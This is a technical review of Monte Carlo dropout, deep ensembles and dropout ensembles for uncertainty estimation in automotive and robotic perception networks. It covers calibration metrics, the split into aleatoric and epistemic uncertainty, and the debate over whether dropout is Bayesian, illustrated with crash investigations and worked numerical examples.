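# Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles in safety-critical perception: quality of uncertainty, memory, latency and certification

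## What does it mean for a perception network to be uncertain?

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data (mostly camera images, but also radar and lidar returns) into a description of the surroundings that a car, train or aircraft can act on. Its outputs are guesses, and some are much worse than others. Uncertainty estimation attaches a number to each output so that the system can treat weak guesses differently from strong ones. Two common methods obtain that number by making several predictions for the same input and measuring how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) runs one network several times with random units switched off, while a deep ensemble runs several separately trained networks. Both need more computation than a single prediction, on hardware with limited memory and little time to respond. The developer must still convince an assessor that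 the whole system is safe.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, begin with a crash that motivates much of this work. In May 2016 a car with driver assistance was in the first fatal crash of its kind, and in their account the perception system had confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Suppose the network gave those pixels a score of 0.98 for "sky". The planning software would then receive an open road with a high score, and nothing in that input would make it brake. Kendall and Gal argue that if the network had assigned high uncertainty to the wrong label, the system might have made a better decision and likely avoided the disaster.

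A better documented crash shows why it matters how a vehicle handles a doubtful label. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report lists the labels in sequence. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle. Lidar then gave "other", "vehicle", several alternations between the two, "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again, but never "pedestrian". At each change the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it could not work out where she was heading, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB's table contains no confidence scores, so the crash does not prove that the network was overconfident. But the changing labels were a sign of uncertainty that the software was not designed to use. The NTSB gave the probable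 cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### Why the network's own score is not enough

What a perception network outputs depends on the task. A classifier gives one label per image, an object detector gives boxes with a class and a score for each, semantic segmentation gives a class for every pixel, and depth estimation gives every pixel a distance. Wherever the output is a class, the last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

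$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax only compares the listed classes with one another, so the largest $p_c$ isn't necessarily the probability that the label is right. If the classes are car, pedestrian, cyclist and sky, the probabilities for an image of a horse-drawn cart must still sum to one across those four, with nothing left over for "none of these".

A network can become more confident as inputs move further from its training data. Most vision networks of the 2010s used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input stays in one region, where the gap between the top two logits keeps growing with distance. With two classes and a gap of 1, the softmax score is 0.73. Five times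 as far out, the gap is 5 and the score is 0.993; at ten times, the score is 0.99995, even though the input is no more familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens almost always. However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot grow without limit on real images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem explains a general tendency but cannot be used to predict the score of a particular unfamiliar photograph.

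Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, cite experimental reports that image classifiers often give high-confidence predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Confidence scores can also be misleading on familiar data. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the classifiers of their day were more accurate than earlier ones, but their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, noted that other studies had corroborated some, but not all, of those findings.

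Two gaps remain even if the softmax score is perfect. A standard depth network outputs a distance but no score. A detector scores only the objects it finds, so an object it misses has no score. For example, a car nearing a pedestrian crossing needs the probability that someone is there even when its system has detected nobody, according to ERR Novaator's *Uus meetod viib närvivõrgu enesekindluse tegeliku täpsusega kooskõlla*, an Estonian news report on Markus Kängsepp's doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu.

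### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, which more training data would not remove. For example, a figure eighty metres away in fog may be only a dozen pixels high, and training on more such images will not sharpen those pixels. When Kendall and Gal mapped aleatoric uncertainty over street scenes, it was high along the edges of objects and on objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could remove it. Houben and colleagues mention a street carnival or a bicycle race, which may not have been in the network's training data. In one of Kendall and Gal's examples, the network missed a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty rose there but aleatoric uncertainty did not.

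With $K$ predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for one input, averaging to $\bar p$, the usual way to separate the two relies on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

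Suppose two predictions each assign probability 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "post". Their average is an even split, and the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric because each prediction is itself evenly split. If instead one prediction assigns 1.0 to "pedestrian" and the other assigns 1.0 to "post", the average and total uncertainty are unchanged, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the average alone.

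Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty need different remedies. Slowing down may help in fog, since a figure gets larger in the image as the car approaches, but a carnival unlike anything in the training data requires new data or a system that avoids such scenes. Kendall and Gal argued that with large datasets, aleatoric uncertainty is more useful to model, since plentiful data removes most epistemic uncertainty. They also found that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data, which matters more for a safety case than their argument about large datasets.

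Researchers don't all define aleatoric uncertainty the same way. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review from Bosch Car Multimedia, describes a competing definition, in which it is the error the best possible predictor would still make. Nobody can compute that error, because it would require having that predictor. The entropy formula instead gives the irreducible uncertainty according to the current model, which may be wrong.

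Young (2026) goes further in a preprint, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, and proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data removes, can contradict the usual measure, the epistemic term above. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one place, where labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit determines the label at a second place. The epistemic term at the second place is one full bit. No amount of data from the first place lowers it, but a single observation at the second place removes it. Similarly, if a fleet records only dry roads, another million dry kilometres may not reduce the network's uncertainty about snow, while one winter trip may reduce it a lot.

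### The conditions a system is built for

Where a network should be uncertain depends partly on its declared operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to the NTSB's summary, US federal policy in 2016 called for an ODD to cover speed range, roadways, geographic area and environmental conditions. Uber's limits in Tempe set a maximum speed of 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain or snow, and roads with accumulated snow, but did not restrict lighting conditions.

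An ODD does not describe what the network has learned. The Tempe car was on a permitted road at a permitted speed, but its system was not designed to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two problems: training may cover the declared domain badly, or the vehicle may meet a different domain from the one it was trained for. Developers can respond to either problem by adding data or redefining the domain.

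In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis after one entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and tightened the weather limits on its vehicles as an interim measure (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). The perception network may not have mislabelled anything. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car, but then let it continue into the water. A vehicle with a good uncertainty estimate can still fail if its rule for acting on that estimate is bad.

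Map position and speed are easy to check against an ODD, but glare on a lens is harder because the evidence is in the degraded image itself. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator escalated an investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software recognises when glare or dust has reduced what its cameras can see. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026).

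### How to judge an uncertainty estimate

A single image has no label for its correct uncertainty, so researchers judge uncertainty estimates over many outputs. They use several measures, which assess different properties of the estimates.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of all outputs with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ outputs:

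$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

$\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of correct outputs in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their mean confidence. Suppose one bin holds 100 outputs with mean confidence 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and the other holds 100 with mean confidence 0.6, of which 55 are correct. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

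Binning can hide calibration errors. A bin might contain 50 outputs with confidence 0.80, of which 45 are correct, and 50 with confidence 0.90, of which 40 are correct. The first group is underconfident and the second overconfident, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Kängsepp's thesis deals with this weakness, but ERR Novaator reports that ECE still gave the best single-number estimate of calibration error in his experiments.

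Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability that the network gave to the true class $y_i$ of each input:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_{i,y_i}$$

A true class with probability 0.9 costs 0.11, one with 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with 0.01 costs 4.6. There is no ceiling, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. NLL also works for depth, provided the network outputs a variance $\sigma^2$ alongside its distance $f$. For a Gaussian error the cost, up to a constant, is

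$$\frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

A small $\sigma^2$ magnifies any error in the first term, and a large $\sigma^2$ increases the second, so the loss penalises both false certainty and high uncertainty on every input. Kendall and Gal trained networks with this loss, and the networks learned aleatoric uncertainty without labels for it.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, with $t_{ic}=1$ for the true class and 0 for the others:

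$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c} (p_{ic}-t_{ic})^2$$

The Brier score never exceeds 2, so a single confidently wrong prediction has less effect on it than on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which has no upper limit. Lower is better for both scores, and both are lowest in expectation when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct output ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is the value expected from random ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It can also measure how well scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but the result then depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the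 researcher picked.

Error after rejection counts the mistakes that remain after discarding the least certain 10% or 20% of outputs. Of these measures, it is the closest to how a vehicle would use the uncertainty estimate. In their plain form, all of these measures give a mislabelled cloud the same weight as a mislabelled child.

### Calibrated, and still no use for finding errors

Three hypothetical networks each decide whether 1,000 image crops contain a pedestrian, and each gets 900 right. Network A gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Network B gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 792 of those are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.54, and 108 of those are right. Network C gives every right answer a confidence of 0.60 and every wrong answer 0.55.

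| Network | ECE | NLL | Brier | AUROC, right against wrong | Error after rejecting 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 10% |
| B | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 1% |
| C | 0.415 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0% |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find its mistakes. Every output has the same confidence, so rejecting a fifth of them means rejecting at random. C has by far the worst calibration, but all its mistakes have lower confidence than its correct outputs. NLL and Brier score combine calibration with the ability to separate mistakes from correct outputs. Both rank C last, which is the wrong ranking for someone who only wants to filter out errors.

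A's defect is more serious than C's. Engineers can often correct stated confidences after training. The standard method is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. It keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. C would need a more flexible correction, but its scores contain the information needed to make one. No correction of the scores can help A, because they don't distinguish one output from another.

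In practice, calibrated networks still make some confident errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such errors in classifiers that the researchers had already calibrated by temperature scaling, so that poor calibration could not explain what they found. Arnez and colleagues stress that this correction is fitted to a validation set and that the model is no longer calibrated on out-of-distribution inputs. Calibration is still useful. ERR Novaator reports that in Kängsepp's experiments, calibrating the probabilities behind the car's map of its surroundings led the planner to better paths, and that the safest paths came from also accounting for the chance of a missed object.

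### Why several predictions, and why they cost

A single pass, one run of the network from input to output, gives one set of probabilities, so the epistemic term in the entropy formula is zero by construction. Multiple predictions can reveal disagreement, and Minderer and colleagues list averaging them among the known ways to improve calibration. But disagreement is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that, under certain idealised training conditions, the spread of an ensemble reflects how its members were initialised and trained, and can shrink to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains. The added latency and memory use are easier to establish. A camera at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so ten consecutive passes of 10 milliseconds each take three times the available time. Running them in parallel saves time only if the hardware has spare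 capacity. A deep ensemble also has to store every member, and Arnez and colleagues note that its parameters and inference time both grow in proportion to the number of members. MC dropout stores only one network but has to run it again for every sample.

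## How do dropout and ensembles produce an uncertainty estimate?

Predictions differ because of random masks in MC dropout, separate training runs in a deep ensemble, and both in a dropout ensemble. The source of the differences determines what the spread of the predictions measures.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting the quirks of their training examples. At each training step a random mask sets some units to zero, so the network cannot lean too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch the masks off after training. MC dropout keeps them on:

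1. Train the network with dropout at rate $r$, the probability that a unit drops out.
2. For a new input, draw a fresh mask. Divide the outputs of the surviving units by $1-r$, so that the expected total stays the same.
3. Run the network with this mask and store the prediction $p_s$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $S$ predictions, then compute their mean and variance:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(p_s-\bar p)^2$$

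Only the dropout layers should be random, so a developer has to switch them on separately. In common software, one switch puts the whole network into training mode, which also changes how batch normalisation layers rescale their inputs.

The spread across dropout passes measures how much the answer depends on particular units. Suppose four units contribute +2.0, +1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 to the logit for "pedestrian". Without dropout, the logit is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Now take a dropout rate of $r = 0.25$ and four passes that each drop a different unit. The probabilities are 0.34, 0.66, 0.94 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If each unit had contributed 0.375 instead, the full logit would still be 1.5, but all four passes would give 0.82 and the spread would be zero. A large spread may go along with unfamiliar input, but the procedure does not compare the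 input with the training data.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the procedure a statistical justification. Bayesian inference treats the network's weights $w$ as unknown. It starts from a prior distribution over them and uses the training data $D$ to turn it into a posterior, $p(w \mid D)$, which favours weights that fit the data. The ideal prediction averages over all possible weights:

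$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For $q$, Gal and Ghahramani chose the distribution that dropout already produces, a matrix of fitted weights for each layer with randomly chosen columns set to zero. Bringing $q$ close to the posterior then means minimising

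$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int q(w)\,\ln p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\,dw \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

Estimating each integral with a single random mask turns the sum into the ordinary dropout training loss. A penalty on large weights, which many training recipes already include as weight decay, approximates the second term. A developer who trained with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted $q$ and only needs to sample from it. Much of the method's appeal is that it works on such networks without retraining.

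### Choosing the rate and the layers

The dropout rate sets the scale of the uncertainty estimate. Dropout at rate $r$ divides each surviving unit's output by $1-r$, so the random factor on each unit has mean 1 and variance $r/(1-r)$. That variance is 0.05 at a rate of 5%, 0.25 at 20% and 1 at 50%. Even with the same learned weights, a linear layer's standard deviation would be more than four times as large at 50% as at 5%.

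Developers usually set the dropout rate by hand, often at 0.5, or try several values, according to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021). *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tried several, found that accuracy was highest at rates between 8% and 18%, and settled on 12.5%. Choosing the rate by accuracy is convenient but doesn't ensure that the spread of the predictions is the right size. A perception team could instead choose the rate with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images.

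Another option is to learn the dropout rate $r$. Training adjusts weights by following gradients, but a mask value that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient with respect to $r$. Concrete Dropout replaces the mask value with a random number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with $r$, so training can adjust the rate together with the weights.

The estimate also depends on where dropout is placed. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation puts it before every layer of weights. In *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis written at the German Aerospace Center, Njieutcheu Tassi (2024) concludes from several studies that one dropout layer near the output is enough, and that adding more there can reduce accuracy without improving the estimate. However, a single late layer can miss some errors because everything before it is deterministic. If those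 earlier layers turn a horse-drawn cart into the same features as a car, the passes will agree about the cart as much as they would about a car.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble needs no masks in operation, and its algorithm is short:

1. Set the weights of $M$ networks to different random starting values.
2. Train each network separately on the same task, with the training examples in a different random order.
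3. Run all $M$ members on the new input and average their predictions, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$. Their spread is the uncertainty estimate.

Ensembles are much older than deep learning, and researchers first built them to improve accuracy. Njieutcheu Tassi credits Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell with making them popular for estimating uncertainty in deep networks.

Ensemble members trained on the same data disagree because a large network has many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and the starting values influence which set training reaches. The members have to give similar answers where training data are plentiful in order to fit them, but their answers can differ where the data do not constrain them.

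Dropout samples can differ much less than ensemble members can, because they all share one set of trained weights and differ only in which units are dropped. Training also reduces their disagreement, since the loss is lower when the weights give the right answer under every mask. Njieutcheu Tassi describes the samples as bounded around a single solution, while an ensemble draws on several.

He also tested whether ensemble members learn different features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, he passed the features extracted by one member to the final layers of another, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 17.7%. He concludes that the members extract different features. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because two networks could compute identical features in a different order and still lose accuracy when combined this way. The uncertainty estimate depends on whether members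 give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and members with very different weights can still compute the same function.

Some developers add more variety by bootstrapping, also called bagging. They train each member on examples drawn at random from the original training set with replacement, so some examples repeat and others are left out. On average, a member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Njieutcheu Tassi cites experiments in which random initialisation gave more useful variety than bagging, which sometimes led to poor calibration. Bagging can also leave a member with few or no images of rare objects, such as wheelchairs, to learn from.

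Bootstrapping also draws only on the original data, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer criticise it in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for having no other source of uncertainty. If no recorded drive includes a collision, neither does any resampled set, and all members may learn to predict "no collision" everywhere. To fix this, they add to each member a second network with random weights that training never changes. The trainable network learns to cancel this random contribution where there are data. Elsewhere the cancellation is incomplete and differs between members, so their predictions disagree.

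### Dropout ensembles and their first use in robots

A dropout ensemble runs each of its $M$ members $S$ times with fresh masks and averages twice:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M S}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_{ms}$$

When each member of an ensemble runs MC dropout, the variance of the pooled samples is the average variance within members plus the variance between the members' means. If one member's samples are 0.8 and 0.9 and another's are 0.1 and 0.2, the total variance is 0.125. Of this, 0.1225 comes from the difference between members, so MC dropout on either network alone would miss nearly all of the disagreement.

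Robots learning to avoid obstacles were an early use. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained networks to predict the probability of a crash from a small camera image and a planned series of movements. They trained each network with dropout, starting from random weights and using its own bootstrap sample of the recorded data. They combined the two techniques because a robot can run only a few bootstrapped networks, and so few often give inaccurate estimates, while dropout needs little computation but underestimates uncertainty. In simulation they used 50 networks with a dropout rate of 0.2. On the real drone and model car they used only 5 networks, with a rate of 0.05, because the system had to run in real time.

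Kahn and colleagues measured the spread of the logits, before conversion to probabilities. Logits of −9 and −3 are far apart, but the corresponding crash probabilities, 0.0001 and 0.047, differ by less than 0.05. The planner added a multiple of the logits' standard deviation to the mean logit, so disagreement raised the estimated risk of collision. It also penalised risky movements more at higher speeds.

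Such a rule might help merely by making a robot more cautious overall. To test this, the researchers replaced the measured spread with a constant. In simulation, small constants made training no safer, and a very large one made it safer but left the drone much worse at its task. The measured spread gave a better trade-off between safety and task performance, so it must have contained some information about the surroundings. The evidence from hardware is more limited. The model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, in results combined from two complete experiments.

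Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) extended the method from fixed obstacles to simulated pedestrians in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*. They ran five networks 20 times each, keeping each unit with probability 0.7, which gave 100 crash predictions for each of 11 possible movements. The inputs were positions and velocities rather than images. The vehicle chose the movement with the lowest weighted sum of mean crash probability, variance and time to the goal. The variance had a negative weight early in training, which encouraged exploration, and the weight rose until the vehicle avoided uncertain movements.

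The researchers then corrupted the inputs in ways that were absent from the training data. The table shows the variance of the crash predictions, summed over the possible movements.

| Condition | Summed variance |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Added sensor noise | 0.82 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 |
| One observation in five dropped | 1.93 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 |

In three of the four corrupted conditions, the vehicle also had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty. With dropped observations, the two did about equally well.

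The system flagged broken sensor data, but its uncertainty did not rise significantly when Lütjens and colleagues tested it on pedestrians who don't cooperate, unlike those in training, who step aside. The danger of such pedestrians had motivated the work. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, or that dropout was overconfident.

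### Separating disagreement from indecision

The entropy formula given earlier applies to all three methods. Its aleatoric term is also called the expected entropy. Its epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which is the average number of bits gained about the label by learning which mask or ensemble member to rely on.

Here are four passes that each predict whether an object is a pedestrian:

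| Probability of "pedestrian" in four passes | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The first three rows have the same average prediction and the same total entropy of one bit, but in the third row 0.71 bits of that total come from disagreement between passes. Mild disagreement, as in the second row, adds very little mutual information, so a threshold on mutual information mainly detects cases where passes are confident and contradict each other.

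In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts to find informative points for further training. In a vehicle fleet, images with high mutual information are likewise worth sending to human labellers, while images on which every pass gives an uncertain prediction may stay ambiguous however many people look at them.

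For distances the split uses variances. If each pass outputs a distance $f_k$ and its own noise variance $\sigma_k^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k-\bar f)^2$$

If four passes estimate a car's distance as 18, 22, 18 and 22 metres, each with a noise variance of 1 square metre, the total variance is 5 square metres, of which 4 come from disagreement between the passes. Gal and Ghahramani's original formula uses a single constant for the noise variance. A driving system needs the version with a separate noise variance for each input, so that the variance can be larger in fog than in clear air.

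### Merging pixels and boxes

Merging predictions is easy in semantic segmentation because each pixel keeps its position from pass to pass. The software averages the class probabilities and applies the entropy split at each pixel, giving one map of total uncertainty and one of disagreement. A planner reacts to objects rather than pixels, so the designers must also decide how to combine the pixel values for each object. An average over a whole lorry can hide a child-sized patch of strong disagreement.

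The outputs of object detectors are harder to merge, because each pass may return a different number of boxes in a different order. Before averaging, the software has to match boxes that refer to the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high shifts sideways by 10 pixels, its IoU with its original position is 3,000/5,000 = 0.6. A 20-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.33.

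Matching takes the boxes from one pass as a reference and pairs each with at most one box from every other pass to maximize the total overlap. Clustering pools the boxes from all passes and groups those whose IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. With either method, the software then averages the class probabilities and coordinates within each group, and the spread of the coordinates measures the uncertainty in the object's position.

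The grouping rule can add uncertainty to the estimate or remove it. With a threshold of 0.5, passes that disagree by 20 pixels about one pedestrian form separate groups that each look precise. A low threshold can merge two people standing close together into one person with a vague position. If the rule only groups boxes with the same label, passes split between "pedestrian" and "post" produce two confident objects in one place, and the estimate no longer shows that the passes disagreed.

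The developer also needs a rule for passes that miss an object. Suppose six of ten passes detect a cyclist, with a mean score of 0.9. Counting the four misses as zeros lowers the mean to 0.54. Leaving them out keeps it at 0.9, but that score doesn't reflect that four passes missed the cyclist. If all ten passes miss the cyclist, there are no detections to group, so neither rule gives an uncertainty estimate.

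Developers can avoid the grouping problem with detectors that score a fixed grid of candidate boxes and remove overlapping ones at the end. They can average each candidate's raw scores over all passes and then remove the overlaps once. This keeps weak evidence from passes that would not have reported the object, but every pass must use the same grid.

### What more passes can and cannot do

The average of $S$ dropout samples is random. If single samples have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error of their average is about $\sigma/\sqrt{S}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the error is about 0.032 for 10 passes and 0.01 for 100, so ten times the computation reduces the error about threefold.

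The variance formula above also underestimates the spread when there are few passes, giving on average $(S-1)/S$ of the true variance, which is 80% for five passes and 50% for two. Dividing by $S-1$ instead of $S$ corrects this bias, but a variance estimated from five passes is still rough.

In a dropout ensemble, the number of members matters more than the number of samples from each. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 both between members and within each member. If five members give 20 samples each, their average estimates what an unlimited number of members would predict with an error of about 0.046. Raising the samples to 200 each only reduces the error to 0.045. The 100 predictions in the pedestrian experiments therefore gave much less information than 100 independent ones would have.

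A separate error arises if the distribution being sampled is the wrong one. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the developer's choice of distribution family limits how good the approximation can be. If dropout's average for an object over unlimited passes would be 0.9 and the ideal Bayesian answer is 0.5, 10,000 passes will give a value very close to 0.9.

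### Is MC dropout Bayesian at all?

Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that dropout approximates the posterior so poorly that it is essentially non-Bayesian. They tested it on a regression problem with ten weights whose true values they knew. Masks on ten weights allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ models, and none of them had the true weights. The dropout distribution therefore assigned the true weights zero probability, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Approximations based on normal distributions had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

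The zero is weak evidence against MC dropout, because any finite collection of models will almost surely miss the exact true weights. A deep ensemble of five would fail the same test. The researchers' other arguments are stronger. All 1,024 models are copies of one set of fitted weights with some entries set to zero, so their arrangement reflects the design of dropout rather than the data. Dropout's approximation always has many peaks, even when the true posterior has only one. The developer also fixes the dropout rate in advance, so the data don't affect how likely each mask is. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that MC dropout in effect changes the model by giving each weight an on/off switch whose probability is not learned from the data.

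Defenders rely on the original derivation. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes training with dropout and weight decay as "proper variational inference at no extra cost". *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) repeats the derivation but gives each model a small width as well as a position, so the true weights have some probability, however slight. That answers the objection about zeros, but the user picks both the width and the dropout rate, so much of the other complaint still stands. Li, Ouermi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*, note the objection but still consider the method valuable.

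A Bayesian posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, and dropout at a fixed rate may not. Take a network with a single weight $w$, trained by squared error on $n$ identical examples whose correct output is 1. With dropout at rate $r$ and no weight decay, the expected loss per example is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

which is lowest at $w = 1-r$. After rescaling, a pass then outputs 1 if the unit survives and 0 if it drops out. At a rate of 0.2, a fifth of all passes return 0, whether the network saw ten examples or ten million. The number $n$ appears nowhere in the result. This matters for any system that has to act repeatedly on what it has learned, and Osband and colleagues warn that many popular uncertainty methods suit such problems badly.

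Learning the dropout rate partly answers this objection. In this example the lowest achievable loss equals $r$, so training that can adjust the rate will push it towards zero, which also shrinks the spread. Larger networks can also reduce the spread on familiar inputs, even at a fixed rate, by distributing their evidence over many units, as in the four-unit example.

Small experiments have given conflicting results on whether dropout's spread grows away from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers on atmospheric carbon dioxide records and had them predict values well beyond the recorded period. Ordinary dropout gave a confident but senseless value. MC dropout's value was also senseless, but its uncertainty was high. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted smaller networks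 to an artificial curve with a gap in the middle of the training data. With two standard Bayesian methods, uncertainty rose inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. MC dropout's spread stayed roughly constant everywhere, and repeating the experiment with other random starting weights did not change that.

Djupskås and colleagues used small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and tested only one dropout rate, so the result does not show how a large vision network would behave. They want further experiments before anyone rejects the method. They also pooled the predictions of several dropout networks trained from different starting weights, and the combined spread did widen in the gap, much as it did with the Bayesian methods. When they removed dropout and varied only the starting weights, the shape of the spread was even closer to that of the Bayesian methods.

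## Which method gives the better uncertainty estimates?

Deep ensembles have beaten MC dropout in most published comparisons on images, but the result depends on what researchers measure and how they set up the dropout network. Few studies give both methods the same amount of computation. Dropout ensembles are usually less confident than either method about unfamiliar images. They are also less confident about images they classify correctly, so their stated confidence is often too low.

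### How ensembles became the reference method

Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly corrupted data, such as photographs with added noise or blur. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, gave good calibration on those images but much worse calibration as the corruption increased. Ensembles performed best under corruption on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit.

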